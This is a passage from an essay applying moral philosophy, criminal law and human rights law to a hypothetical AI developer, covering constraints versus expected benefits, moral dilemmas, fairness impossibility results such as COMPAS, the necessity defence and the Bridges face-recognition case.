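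Even a vast expected benefit may not override a right. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves have argued that when enough value is at stake, constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant, so we should do what is best. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the Stakes Principle and rejects it. He uses T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think they should do so no matter how many viewers are enjoying the match, although enough viewers could make the total enjoyment at stake arbitrarily large. A later version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument applies only to choices that involve no serious constraints. That version can support giving money to safety research, but it doesn't show that anyone may fund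 that research by infringing a serious right.

Extinction is far worse than missing a football match, but Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider the view that a very small chance of a great benefit is only a trivial benefit to the person who gets it. Once the two doubts are taken into account, the firm lowers each living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a billion. A man in jail could say that he is in Jones's position, suffering a serious harm so that billions of people can each have something too small to notice. The firm might answer that his own risk of this harm was also tiny beforehand, at one in 66 million, which is about 15 times as large as the reduction in his risk of death.

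Floris argues from the rights of future people instead of their numbers. Suppose we could spend money either on limiting climate change or on trivial benefits for ourselves. If we choose the trivial benefits, we seem to wrong the people who will live in two thousand years, and to wrong them now, even if a later generation repairs the damage. Floris concludes that they already have rights against us as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

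He thinks, however, that these rights are weaker than ours. Being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, so actual persons have the higher status for now. If the same money could relieve serious hunger today, he would put the hungry first. But a weighty interest of future people can still outweigh a minor interest of ours. His view seems to imply that someone who buries a bomb to go off in two hundred years wrongs its victims less than someone who sets it for tomorrow. Many people will find that hard to believe, since the bomb kills its victims in both cases.

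A more important difference for the example firm is that the people in Floris's climate case will exist and will suffer from what we do. If humanity dies out, most of the people who could have lived never will, and it is doubtful that anyone has a right to be brought into existence. The firm can still say that their lives would have been good and that their absence would be a terrible loss. But it would then be appealing to how much value is at stake, and a man in jail can answer that appeal as Mogensen answers the Stakes Principle.

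## What to do when every option breaks a constraint

Suppose hospitals use the example firm's general model to translate between emergency doctors and patients who don't speak their language. The firm learns that the model sometimes reveals a private person's home address to anyone who words the request a certain way. If the firm leaves the model running, it exposes people who may be hiding from someone. If it switches the model off immediately, some patients may get the wrong treatment. The firm can't decide by weighing a benefit against a right, because both the patients and the people whose addresses could be revealed may have rights at stake.

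Under the conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a case where every option breaks a constraint is a moral dilemma only if the agent has a duty to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind fails the last condition, because protecting people plainly matters more. Not knowing which duty is stronger doesn't make a case a dilemma either. A developer that can't tell whether its new model is dangerous lacks information, which it can often get by waiting and testing.

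### Whether the conflict is real

A firm that says it has no innocent option has often compared only two. Developers usually have at least five:

| Option | What happens in the hospital case | Does the firm do harm or allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The model keeps revealing addresses | Does harm, or enables users to do it |
| Release with limits | Hospitals keep the model behind a filter that blocks addresses | Does harm only if the filter fails |
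| Delay | The next version comes out later | Allows any harm that version would have prevented |
| Withdraw | Hospitals lose the service | Disputed |
| Stop | The firm develops no new models | Allows harm, if it keeps its existing contracts |

Limits would probably be enough here, since doctors need translations and not strangers' addresses. Many supposed dilemmas end at this point.

If the filter doesn't work, the firm has to consider withdrawal. On McMahan's account, someone who withdraws help that depends on her continued effort merely allows harm. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain in *The Paralysis Argument* that for Fiona Woollard it matters whether a missing barrier against harm belonged to the victim, so taking away another person's own protection can count as doing harm. A hospital that dismissed its interpreters because the firm promised to keep the translation service running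 has a much better claim to the service as its own than a hospital on a free trial, which has no such claim. The firm can avoid most of the problem by giving several months' notice, so that hospitals can hire interpreters again.

Leaving the model running isn't neutral either, because a firm can do harm by doing nothing, like Quinn's passenger who doesn't brake the train.

Real conflicts are therefore rarer than developers may suggest. They arise when a firm can't keep all the promises it has made, when a danger is already beyond its control, or when an institution has to use imperfect information to make decisions about people.

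### Three kinds of fairness that cannot go together

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica studied one such tool, COMPAS. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica found is a consequence of the equality Northpointe defended. The formula is

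FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who will reoffend;
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend;
- FNR is the false negative rate, or miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag;
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

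Suppose a county builds a tool of this kind on the example firm's general model. In each of two groups, 80 per cent of its flags are correct (PPV = 0.8) and it misses 30 per cent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.3). The base rate is 50 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other, so the false positive rates are

0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 = 17.5 per cent, and

0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 4.4 per cent.

If each group has 2,000 defendants, 1,000 in the first will reoffend, and the tool flags 700 of them. Since only 80 per cent of its flags are correct, it must flag 875 people in total, including 175 of the 1,000 who would not reoffend. In the second group, 400 will reoffend. The tool flags 280 of them and 350 people in total, including 70 of the 1,600 who would not reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

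The county can make any two of the measures equal by giving up the third:

| What the county equalises | PPV (first / second group) | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and miss rate | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 17.5% / 4.4% |
| Both error rates | 80% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 17.5% / 17.5% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 82.5% / 30% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

The tool would have to flag another 210 harmless people in the second group to match the second row, which would help nobody in the first group. It could match the third row by randomly discarding three-quarters of its flags in the first group, but it would then miss most of the reoffenders there, who also harm people.

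*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) explains that a closely related theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Neither held in the Florida data that Chouldechova used, where 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Hiding people's group from the tool doesn't solve the problem. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if base rates differ, a developer who removes all information about group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, is left with nothing useful for prediction.

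Changing the base rates would work. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) suggests doing so by tackling their social causes, which is a good aim but would take too long to help a judge deciding cases now. Changing only the data is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to make base rates equal. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they used data from audit studies. People may also change their behaviour in response to a tool. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equal PPV are then sometimes possible together, but in some cases only if the stakes differ between groups, which would replace one inequality with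 another.

### Whether each kind of fairness is a right

If every defendant had a right to all three equalities, the county would violate somebody's rights whichever tool it chose. But defendants may not have a right to all three.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for this with an example about coins, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. Each person has a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. In a simplified version, everyone's coin in one room has a 60 per cent chance of heads, and everyone's coin in another room has a 40 per cent chance. The algorithm therefore predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Its false positive rate, the share of coins landing tails that it predicted would land heads, is 100 per cent in the first room and zero in the second.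 Yet it used the only relevant fact in the same way for everybody, and it is hard to see whom it treated unfairly.

Defendants differ from coins because many of these tools are tested against new arrests, and someone's chance of arrest depends partly on which streets the police patrol. A high base rate may therefore reflect an earlier injustice. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns that intuitions about such simple cases can mislead us about real algorithms. Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, adds that a measure may be a requirement of fairness in one case and not in another. Each measure also depends on assumptions about who has equal moral claims, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, and people can dispute those assumptions.

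A harmless man in the first group has a right that the court not jail him on weak evidence or hold his race against him, but he seems to have no right that the two groups' average error rates match. The court can respect his rights, and those of people in the other group, by demanding more evidence before it jails anyone, and far more for rare crimes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that if 2 per cent of defendants would commit a violent felony before trial, only 8 per cent of flags from a tool as accurate as COMPAS would be correct. A court that relied on those flags would detain 12.5 people for each offence it prevented, and equal error rates would not justify that.

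The county can also change what it does when the tool flags someone. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help. If the tool then flags a man by mistake, he gets support he doesn't need, which infringes none of his rights. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

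So the impossibility result doesn't show that every option wrongs someone. A gap in error rates may still show that a developer collected worse data about one group. Even when the data are equally good, one group bears more of the mistakes, and its members can fairly ask what the county will do for them.

### If almost every act harms someone

MacAskill and Mogensen offer a more general reason to think that constraints leave us with no permissible way to live:

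1. Almost anything you do has large effects that you can't foresee. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others.
2. You have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, or more rescues than deaths.
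3. People who believe in constraints hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to help and the reasons against allowing harm.
4. The possible deaths therefore count for more than the possible rescues, and you should do as little as you can.

To support the last step, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. Someone who accepts constraints should refuse to roll, and a trip to the supermarket looks much the same. They think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that it shows the usual view of constraints needs revising.

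MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that unforeseeable effects don't count, because it seems to need a fixed cut-off for small probabilities, which has the drawbacks Barrington described. Another reply is that you don't do harm if other people's free choices come between your act and the result. But it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere.

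*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might cover only harms that we intend or use as a means. Such constraints wouldn't forbid a shopping trip, because nobody intends the distant accidents that follow from it. This is a substantial concession, according to the post, since they also wouldn't stop a driver from running over one person on the way to rescue five.

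Unruh (2023) gives a more promising answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. Unruh holds that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, you may buy milk, but dangerous driving is still subject to the constraint. The difficult case is an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Every resident may be safer with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town may not use it.

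The example firm's bargain resembles that ambulance. Its software raises a person's chance of wrongful arrest, while its research, if the firm is right, lowers her chance of dying by more. Whether Unruh's answer excuses the firm depends on whether we add the two risks together. We have good reason not to, because selling the software and doing the research are separate acts, and the firm could do one without the other.

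A defender of rights could instead say that only risks above some threshold violate them, or that every infringement is permissible if the agent compensates the victim. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* argues that both approaches face serious practical problems. For instance, you can't compensate the victim of a crash in 2300 that you helped cause.

MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. This doesn't justify a developer in causing arrests that it expects, because the argument concerns harms that nobody can foresee. The solution may also fail by the argument's own standard, because an act that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely, and the argument gives harms more weight than benefits.

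### Rules for a conflict that remains

Return to the hospitals, and suppose that the filter doesn't work. A violent man is using the model to look for his former wife, and the firm can stop him only by shutting it down tonight. It has promised each of 300 hospitals a month's notice. Three rules might guide it, and they can conflict:

- **The more stringent right prevails.** The woman's claim that the firm not endanger her life is stronger than a hospital's claim to notice, so the firm should shut the model down.
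- **Choose the fewest infringements.** Leaving the model on infringes one person's right, and shutting it down breaks 300 promises, so the firm should leave it on.
- **Choose the least harmful option.** If hospitals can reach interpreters by telephone, the firm should shut the model down. If several patients would probably die, it should leave it on.

Counting infringements is the weakest of these, because it treats a late notice as equal to endangering someone's life. Choosing the least harm is better, but it ignores the difference between doing and allowing harm, which is the reason people believed in constraints. The stringency rule fits the hospital case best, but it has no agreed scale and doesn't help when claims are equally strong. If patients would die because the firm had persuaded hospitals to dismiss their interpreters, the patients' claims might be about as stringent as the woman's,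 and it would then be reasonable to consider how many people were in danger.

Sometimes even comparing numbers doesn't settle which option to choose. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Philosophers who deny that true dilemmas exist say that she should save one and does no wrong whichever she saves. They compare her to someone who can reach only one of two drowning people.

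Others think Sophie does wrong either way. Some, most famously Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus, argue from guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and it would be disturbing if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, she must have done wrong. Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but has done nothing wrong.

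True dilemmas also raise a logical problem. If you ought to save the first child and ought to save the second, it seems that you ought to save both. But if "ought" implies "can", you have no duty to save both, because you can't. Anyone who believes in true dilemmas has to give up one of these principles, and Williams gave up the principle that two duties combine into a duty to do both.

The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable because breaking them does harm that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit makes up for. If she is right, a firm that chose the better of two terrible options would still have wronged someone, though it would have just as much reason to choose that option.

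### Dilemmas of one's own making

Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain conditions that account for apparent exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that people can face true dilemmas, but only through their own earlier wrongdoing. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises must break one of them, and the fault is his rather than a flaw in morality. Sophie's case is hard for this view because she did nothing wrong to bring about her choice. A follower of Donagan would have to say that she acts rightly whichever child she saves.

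A developer may say that it must either infringe people's rights or let reckless rivals lead the race to build powerful AI. If it helped to start that race, Donagan's view suggests that we should ask whether its earlier conduct was wrong at the time before we sympathise. A developer that reasonably but mistakenly expected to slow its rivals down is in a different position from one that knew it would provoke them.

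The developer probably also doesn't face a dilemma, since it can pause without infringing anyone's rights, unless it has made conflicting promises. Suppose it told investors it would release a new model every four months and told the public it would pause whenever safety tests were inconclusive. If a test is inconclusive, it has to break one of these promises. It should pause, because the public's safety matters more than the investors' money, but it wronged the investors by making a promise it knew it might have to break.

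Thomas Hill objects to the idea that people can, by doing wrong, leave themselves with no right option. He says morality takes into account that people are imperfect, and calls on them at each new moment "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". He seems right about what a developer should do now, since a guilty developer needs guidance as much as an innocent one. The developer's past wrongdoing matters more for deciding who should bear the consequences of that choice.

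### What the firm still owes

W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person who was expecting him, but owing this doesn't prove that he did wrong. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda. A decent coach will still talk to Belinda, encourage her and suggest how she could improve. Philosophy Talk's *Self-Deception and Moral Dilemmas* reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's stronger claim that a person facing a dilemma must compensate people or minimise the damage on the side she doesn't choose.

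If the example firm shuts the model down tonight, it should therefore call the hospitals, refund their payments and pay for interpreters. If it decides it has to leave the model on, it should pay for somewhere safe for the woman to stay and warn her at once, while she can still protect herself, because compensating her later would be a poor substitute for a warning.

The county's duty to make amends is harder to meet, because nobody knows exactly whom it has harmed. Of the 875 people its tool flags in the first group, 175 would have stayed out of trouble, but if the court jails all 875, none of those 175 can prove it. The county therefore owes something to everyone it flags. It should tell them that it used a score and how often such scores are wrong, and give them a prompt hearing to challenge the score. It could also compensate people for time spent in jail if no court later convicts them.

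Paying doesn't entitle the firm or the county to do the same thing again. After that night, the firm knows it may have to shut the model down without notice, so if it signs next year's contracts without arranging backup interpreters, the next conflict will be its fault.

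## What the necessity defence in law would permit

A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's firewood to stay alive. In most legal systems that grew out of English law, she can plead necessity, also called the choice-of-evils defence, which is for people who commit what would otherwise be a crime in order to avoid a greater evil. If the plea succeeds, the court treats her actions as justified and acquits her. This defence is the closest thing in criminal law to the example firm's argument.

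### What a defendant has to show

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm to herself or someone else, on three conditions:

- the harm is greater than the one that the law she broke exists to prevent;
- the law has no exception or defence of its own for that specific situation;
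- the legislature has not plainly chosen to rule the justification out.

The court considers her beliefs in deciding whether the storm would have killed her, but it decides for itself which evil is greater. The Code's official commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike and floods a farm because nothing else will save a town. He has a defence even if people on the farm drown.

Common-law versions of the defence are mostly stricter. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant must show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. Federal courts also ask whether the defendant could reasonably expect her act to directly prevent the harm.

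The Code does not separately require an emergency, and it is more lenient than California law towards a defendant who is at fault for creating the danger. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a forest fire, then deliberately burns a neighbour's field as a firebreak to save a village. Under the Code, he can plead necessity if prosecutors charge him with burning the field on purpose, but not if they charge him with an offence for which carelessness is enough. In California, he could lose the defence altogether because he carelessly started the fire.

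### The cabin boy, the twins and the dock

In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges held that two sailors who killed a cabin boy to survive were guilty of murder. Their yacht, the *Mignonette*, had sunk in the South Atlantic, leaving four people in an open boat with almost no food or water. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, killed Richard Parker, who was seventeen and very ill. Another sailor, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to it. The three survivors ate the body and were rescued four days later. The jury found that they would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker would probably have died before them. The Crown reduced the death sentences to six months in prison, but the murder convictions stood. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" Dudley and Stephens had judged it themselves, and they had chosen to kill the weakest person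 in the boat. A company would also be judging its own case if it estimated its benefit to humanity and then decided whose rights to violate.

*Re A*, a decision of the English Court of Appeal in 2000, shows how narrow an exception to that ruling has to be. The case concerned conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs did not work, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both, and doctors expected the strain to kill them within months. Separating them would save Jodie but kill Mary at once. The parents refused consent, but all three judges allowed the operation, for somewhat different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. He reasoned that nobody had to select a victim, because Mary could not live long whatever the doctors did, and that Mary's dependence on her sister was killing Jodie. None of this is true of the people whom the police wrongly arrest. Robert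 Dillon was at home 300 miles away, threatened nobody, and would have come to no harm if left alone.

Even if the example firm were acquitted, it might still have to compensate the people arrested, as it would morally. In a Minnesota civil case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves beat it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. However, *Vincent* dealt with a damaged dock and does not settle what is owed for a night in jail.

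### The example firm in court

A defendant needs the necessity defence only if she has broken a law, and selling face-matching software to the police is legal in most places. Suppose, then, that a state makes it a crime to sell such software without the precautions that would cut the wrongful arrests caused by the firm's software from five a year to one. The firm ignores the law and, when prosecutors charge it, pleads necessity. It argues that the $500,000 it saves each year by skipping the precautions pays for research that makes extinction less likely.

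**A greater harm avoided.** The court should compare 80 expected lives with four arrests, rather than 8,000 with five as the firm would like, because obeying the law would only shrink the research budget by 1 per cent, not end the research. The firm wins that comparison if the court accepts its figures. But on those same figures, the saving changes whether humanity survives in about one case in 100 million, so it is hard to call it necessary to avoid extinction. The law sets no minimum probability, and the hiker doesn't have to prove that she would certainly have frozen, but she can point to the snow as evidence of danger. In this respect the defence seems closer to the two-part rule for uncertain benefits than to the product rule. To repair its claim, the firm would need evidence outsiders could check that there is a specific danger and that the saving would substantially reduce it.

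In California the plea clearly fails the imminence requirement, because a catastrophe at some unknown date is not an emergency. The firm can reasonably reply that by the time powerful AI is about to kill people, it may be too late to stop it. Paul Robinson, a scholar of criminal law, makes a similar point with a ship that springs a slow leak soon after leaving port. If the captain refuses to turn back, the crew should not have to wait until the ship is about to sink, far from land, before they mutiny. The example supports the Code's decision not to require imminence. But the crew know about the leak and that this is their last chance to reach the shore. The firm would have to show that this year's $500,000 was a similar last chance to prevent a catastrophe.

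**No lawful alternative.** Under the Code, this is the first requirement the plea clearly fails, whatever the judge thinks about AI. The firm could obey the law and find the $500,000 outside its research budget. To meet the requirement, it would have to show that it had no money left outside that budget and that no government or charity would pay for the work.

The necessity defence requires a causal link between the act and the prevention of harm. The captain in Duluth could see that the ropes were holding his ship, but the firm can't as easily tell whether the money it saves pays for extra research, or whether that research works. A separate account for the money and an independent review would help show whether the savings fund extra research, but they could hardly settle whether the research works.

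**The legislature must not have already ruled out the defence.** A legislature that requires precautions normally knows that vendors will have to pay for them, so that cost is unlikely to support the defence. If the legislature also heard the firm's argument about research and refused an exemption, the defence would fail. In 2001 the US Supreme Court rejected a medical necessity defence from a cannabis cooperative in Oakland because Congress had already decided that the drug had no accepted medical use. The firm would have a stronger case if the legislature had not considered its situation when passing the law.

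**Fault in creating the danger.** Because the firm's general model adds to the risk of extinction, a California jury could easily find that the firm had substantially contributed to the emergency. The firm would do better under the Code, where carelessness in creating the danger doesn't remove the defence to a crime that requires intent. Even if the firm was careless to build the model, it sold the software deliberately. It could avoid the problem entirely only if the danger came from other people's work.

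A plea that fixed all these problems would be much stronger. Suppose the firm learns on a Saturday night that two of its customers plan to release a pathogen on Monday, following instructions from another company's model. Their stored messages show where the laboratory is. No judge can issue a warrant in time, so an employee sends the messages to the police, although the law would normally forbid it, and the police find the laboratory. The employee has a strong defence, though she may not need it, since American law already lets a provider give messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone's life in danger. But she could not use this emergency to justify copying every customer's messages to train a monitor.

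### Protesters who pleaded necessity

People have already pleaded necessity on the ground that AI may kill everyone, but they were trying to stop a developer. The activist group Stop AI announced that two members would use the defence at a trial for blocking OpenAI's entrances in San Francisco in September and October 2024. Its reason was that the company "is building something that could kill everyone".

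The case that reached a jury came from a later protest. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. The police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. They refused. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at a local college for more than forty years. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that when her trial began, it was still uncertain whether the court would let her lawyer argue necessity, and that a judge had quashed a subpoena for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

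In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary, and the AI researcher David Krueger, who supports her, says the same in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports her lawyer as saying that the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Her sentence was 14 days, of which she had to serve seven. The press accounts don't describe what the judge told the jury about necessity, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention the defence. The verdict binds no other court, and because jurors give no reasons, nobody outside the jury room knows which element of the defence she failed to prove.

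Her claim of necessity had clear weaknesses. Before the trial she told the public broadcaster KQED that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", which is a long time frame for an emergency. She could have protested lawfully on the sidewalk, though that would have left the door unblocked. She could also have lobbied, and after her conviction she told Gazetteer SF that the group had begun demonstrating at City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". The blockade also had a weak causal link to preventing the harm, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Her position on fault was better than a developer's, however, because she had done nothing to create the danger.

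A federal court might not have let a jury consider her plea. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled out the necessity defence for protesters who break a law they are not protesting, such as a law against trespass. The case arose from a protest in an Arizona tax office against American policy in El Salvador. California's courts need not follow that ruling.

Judges can also exclude evidence about extinction when the legal question doesn't depend on it. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn. A few weeks earlier, in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, a federal judge had told lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk claimed that his former partners had broken promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit,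 so we can infer little from that decision about how a court would treat evidence of AI risk in a necessity case.

If courts accepted a developer's argument from expected lives saved, protesters could use the same argument against the developer. Suppose a protester sincerely believes that blocking an entrance lowers the probability of extinction by only one in a billion. By the firm's method, she would save 8 expected lives by committing a few hours of trespass. A court that had acquitted the firm on this reasoning would have trouble convicting her, and if it acquitted her too, it would have approved both the firm's business and her attempt to shut it down.

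### An emergency and a business plan

Courts keep the necessity defence narrow partly because they fear that people will abuse it, so conduct by the firm that fails the legal test may still be morally right.

A more basic difference is that a court normally hears the plea after a single act, when it can find out how bad the storm was and whether the cabin had a telephone. The defendant also risks prison if the jury disagrees with her, which gives her a reason to be sure. The directors of a company that can pay a fine out of revenue have less reason to be careful.

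*Re A* is a partial exception, since the judges gave permission in advance. But they permitted one operation on two known patients, after hearing from the doctors, the parents and a lawyer for Mary. The example firm wants to renew hundreds of police contracts every year, and nobody can represent the people the police will wrongly arrest, because nobody yet knows who they are.

Repetition also weakens the defence. The hiker who breaks into the cabin once has an emergency, but she needs the owner's permission if she plans to spend every winter there without paying. A firm that expects to rely on the same necessity next year has a year to ask the legislature for an exemption. If the legislature refuses, the defence fails because the legislature has already chosen between the competing harms.

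## How human rights courts weigh a right against a public aim

If a legislature gave the example firm its exemption, the people harmed could still challenge the law. In Europe they would rely mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that national courts apply and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets. A human rights court can examine a policy the government means to follow for years, whereas a criminal court hearing a plea of necessity considers a single act.

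### Five questions in order

Most of the Convention rights that AI affects are qualified, which means that a state may interfere with them for certain public purposes. Article 8, for instance, protects private life, but it allows interference that is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety. British judges test this with five questions. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, explain the first, and the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) lists the other four, which make up the test of proportionality:

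1. Does the measure have a legal basis, with published rules clear enough for people to foresee what it could mean for them?
2. Is its aim legitimate, and important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
3. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
4. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
5. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

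A measure has to pass on all five questions, and judges weigh the whole benefit against the whole harm only at the last. Someone who compares expected lives with arrests has gone straight to the fifth question. A state that let the firm skip the precautions that would prevent four wrongful arrests a year would probably lose on the fourth, because the firm could find the money for its research elsewhere. The judges would then not need to discuss the 8,000 lives.

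### Putting numbers on a fair balance

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the best-known account of this weighing. He treats most constitutional rights as principles that a state must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. The more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to advance the competing one. Requiring health warnings on cigarette packs, for example, is easy to justify because it restricts a tobacco company's freedom only slightly and greatly benefits public health.

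Alexy grades both the interference and the gain to the public aim as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He also grades the evidence for each as certain (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4). If the right and the aim are equally important in the abstract, their relative weight is

(seriousness of the interference × reliability) / (importance of the gain × reliability).

The right prevails if the result is above one, and the aim prevails if it is below. Suppose a government wants to read everybody's private messages to prevent attacks. The interference is serious and certain. The gain would be serious too, but it is only plausible that reading the messages would prevent attacks. The result is (4 × 1)/(4 × 1/2) = 2, so the right prevails. If the gain were certain, the result would be one, a stalemate that Alexy leaves to the legislature.

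This gives a court a reason to demand better evidence for graver interferences, but it does little to settle the example firm's case. Alexy grades how much a measure would *advance* an aim, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction might count as light because the change is so small, or as serious because so many lives depend on it. People who disagree about whether to use the product rule or the two-part rule would also disagree about which grade to give. Alexy's scale for evidence also gives speculative benefits a lot of weight, because the weakest evidence that a court may consider divides a benefit by only four, whereas two ordinary doubts divided the firm's benefit by a thousand.

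Jürgen Habermas objected that this approach turns rights into interests. If a right is one value among others, a strong enough public aim can always outweigh it, and it loses the priority that made it a right. Alexy's defenders reply that judges have to justify each grade in public, and that grave interferences become very hard to justify. This reply answers the charge that balancing is arbitrary better than it answers Habermas's objection. A constraint is supposed to hold even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, whereas Alexy's formula allows the interference if the aim outweighs the right even slightly. A court could give the right a higher abstract weight from the start, which would work much like a threshold.

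### Face recognition in court

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras scanned perhaps 500,000 passing faces and compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was on no list, was near the cameras twice. He lost in the lower court and appealed on five grounds, three of which succeeded, as the Court of Appeal summarised in August 2020:

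| Bridges's complaint | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate legal basis | Succeeded | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
| Disproportionate | Failed | The possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| Poor data protection assessment | Succeeded | The police had assumed that they were not infringing Article 8 |
| No ruling on a required policy document | Failed | The requirement was not yet in force when the police scanned him |
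| Breach of the equality duty | Succeeded | The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased |

The judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but they found that the police should have checked whether it was. A public body in Britain therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody has told it about a bias.

On proportionality, Bridges's lawyer argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that each person's loss was as negligible as his, and that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". They allowed that a court might count everybody if someone challenged a general policy, but Bridges had complained about two occasions. This reasoning is awkward for civil liberties groups, since mass surveillance usually intrudes slightly on each of a great many people. It also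 creates a difficulty for the example firm, which needs to explain why eight billion tiny reductions in risk add up to a large benefit if half a million tiny intrusions don't add up to a large one.

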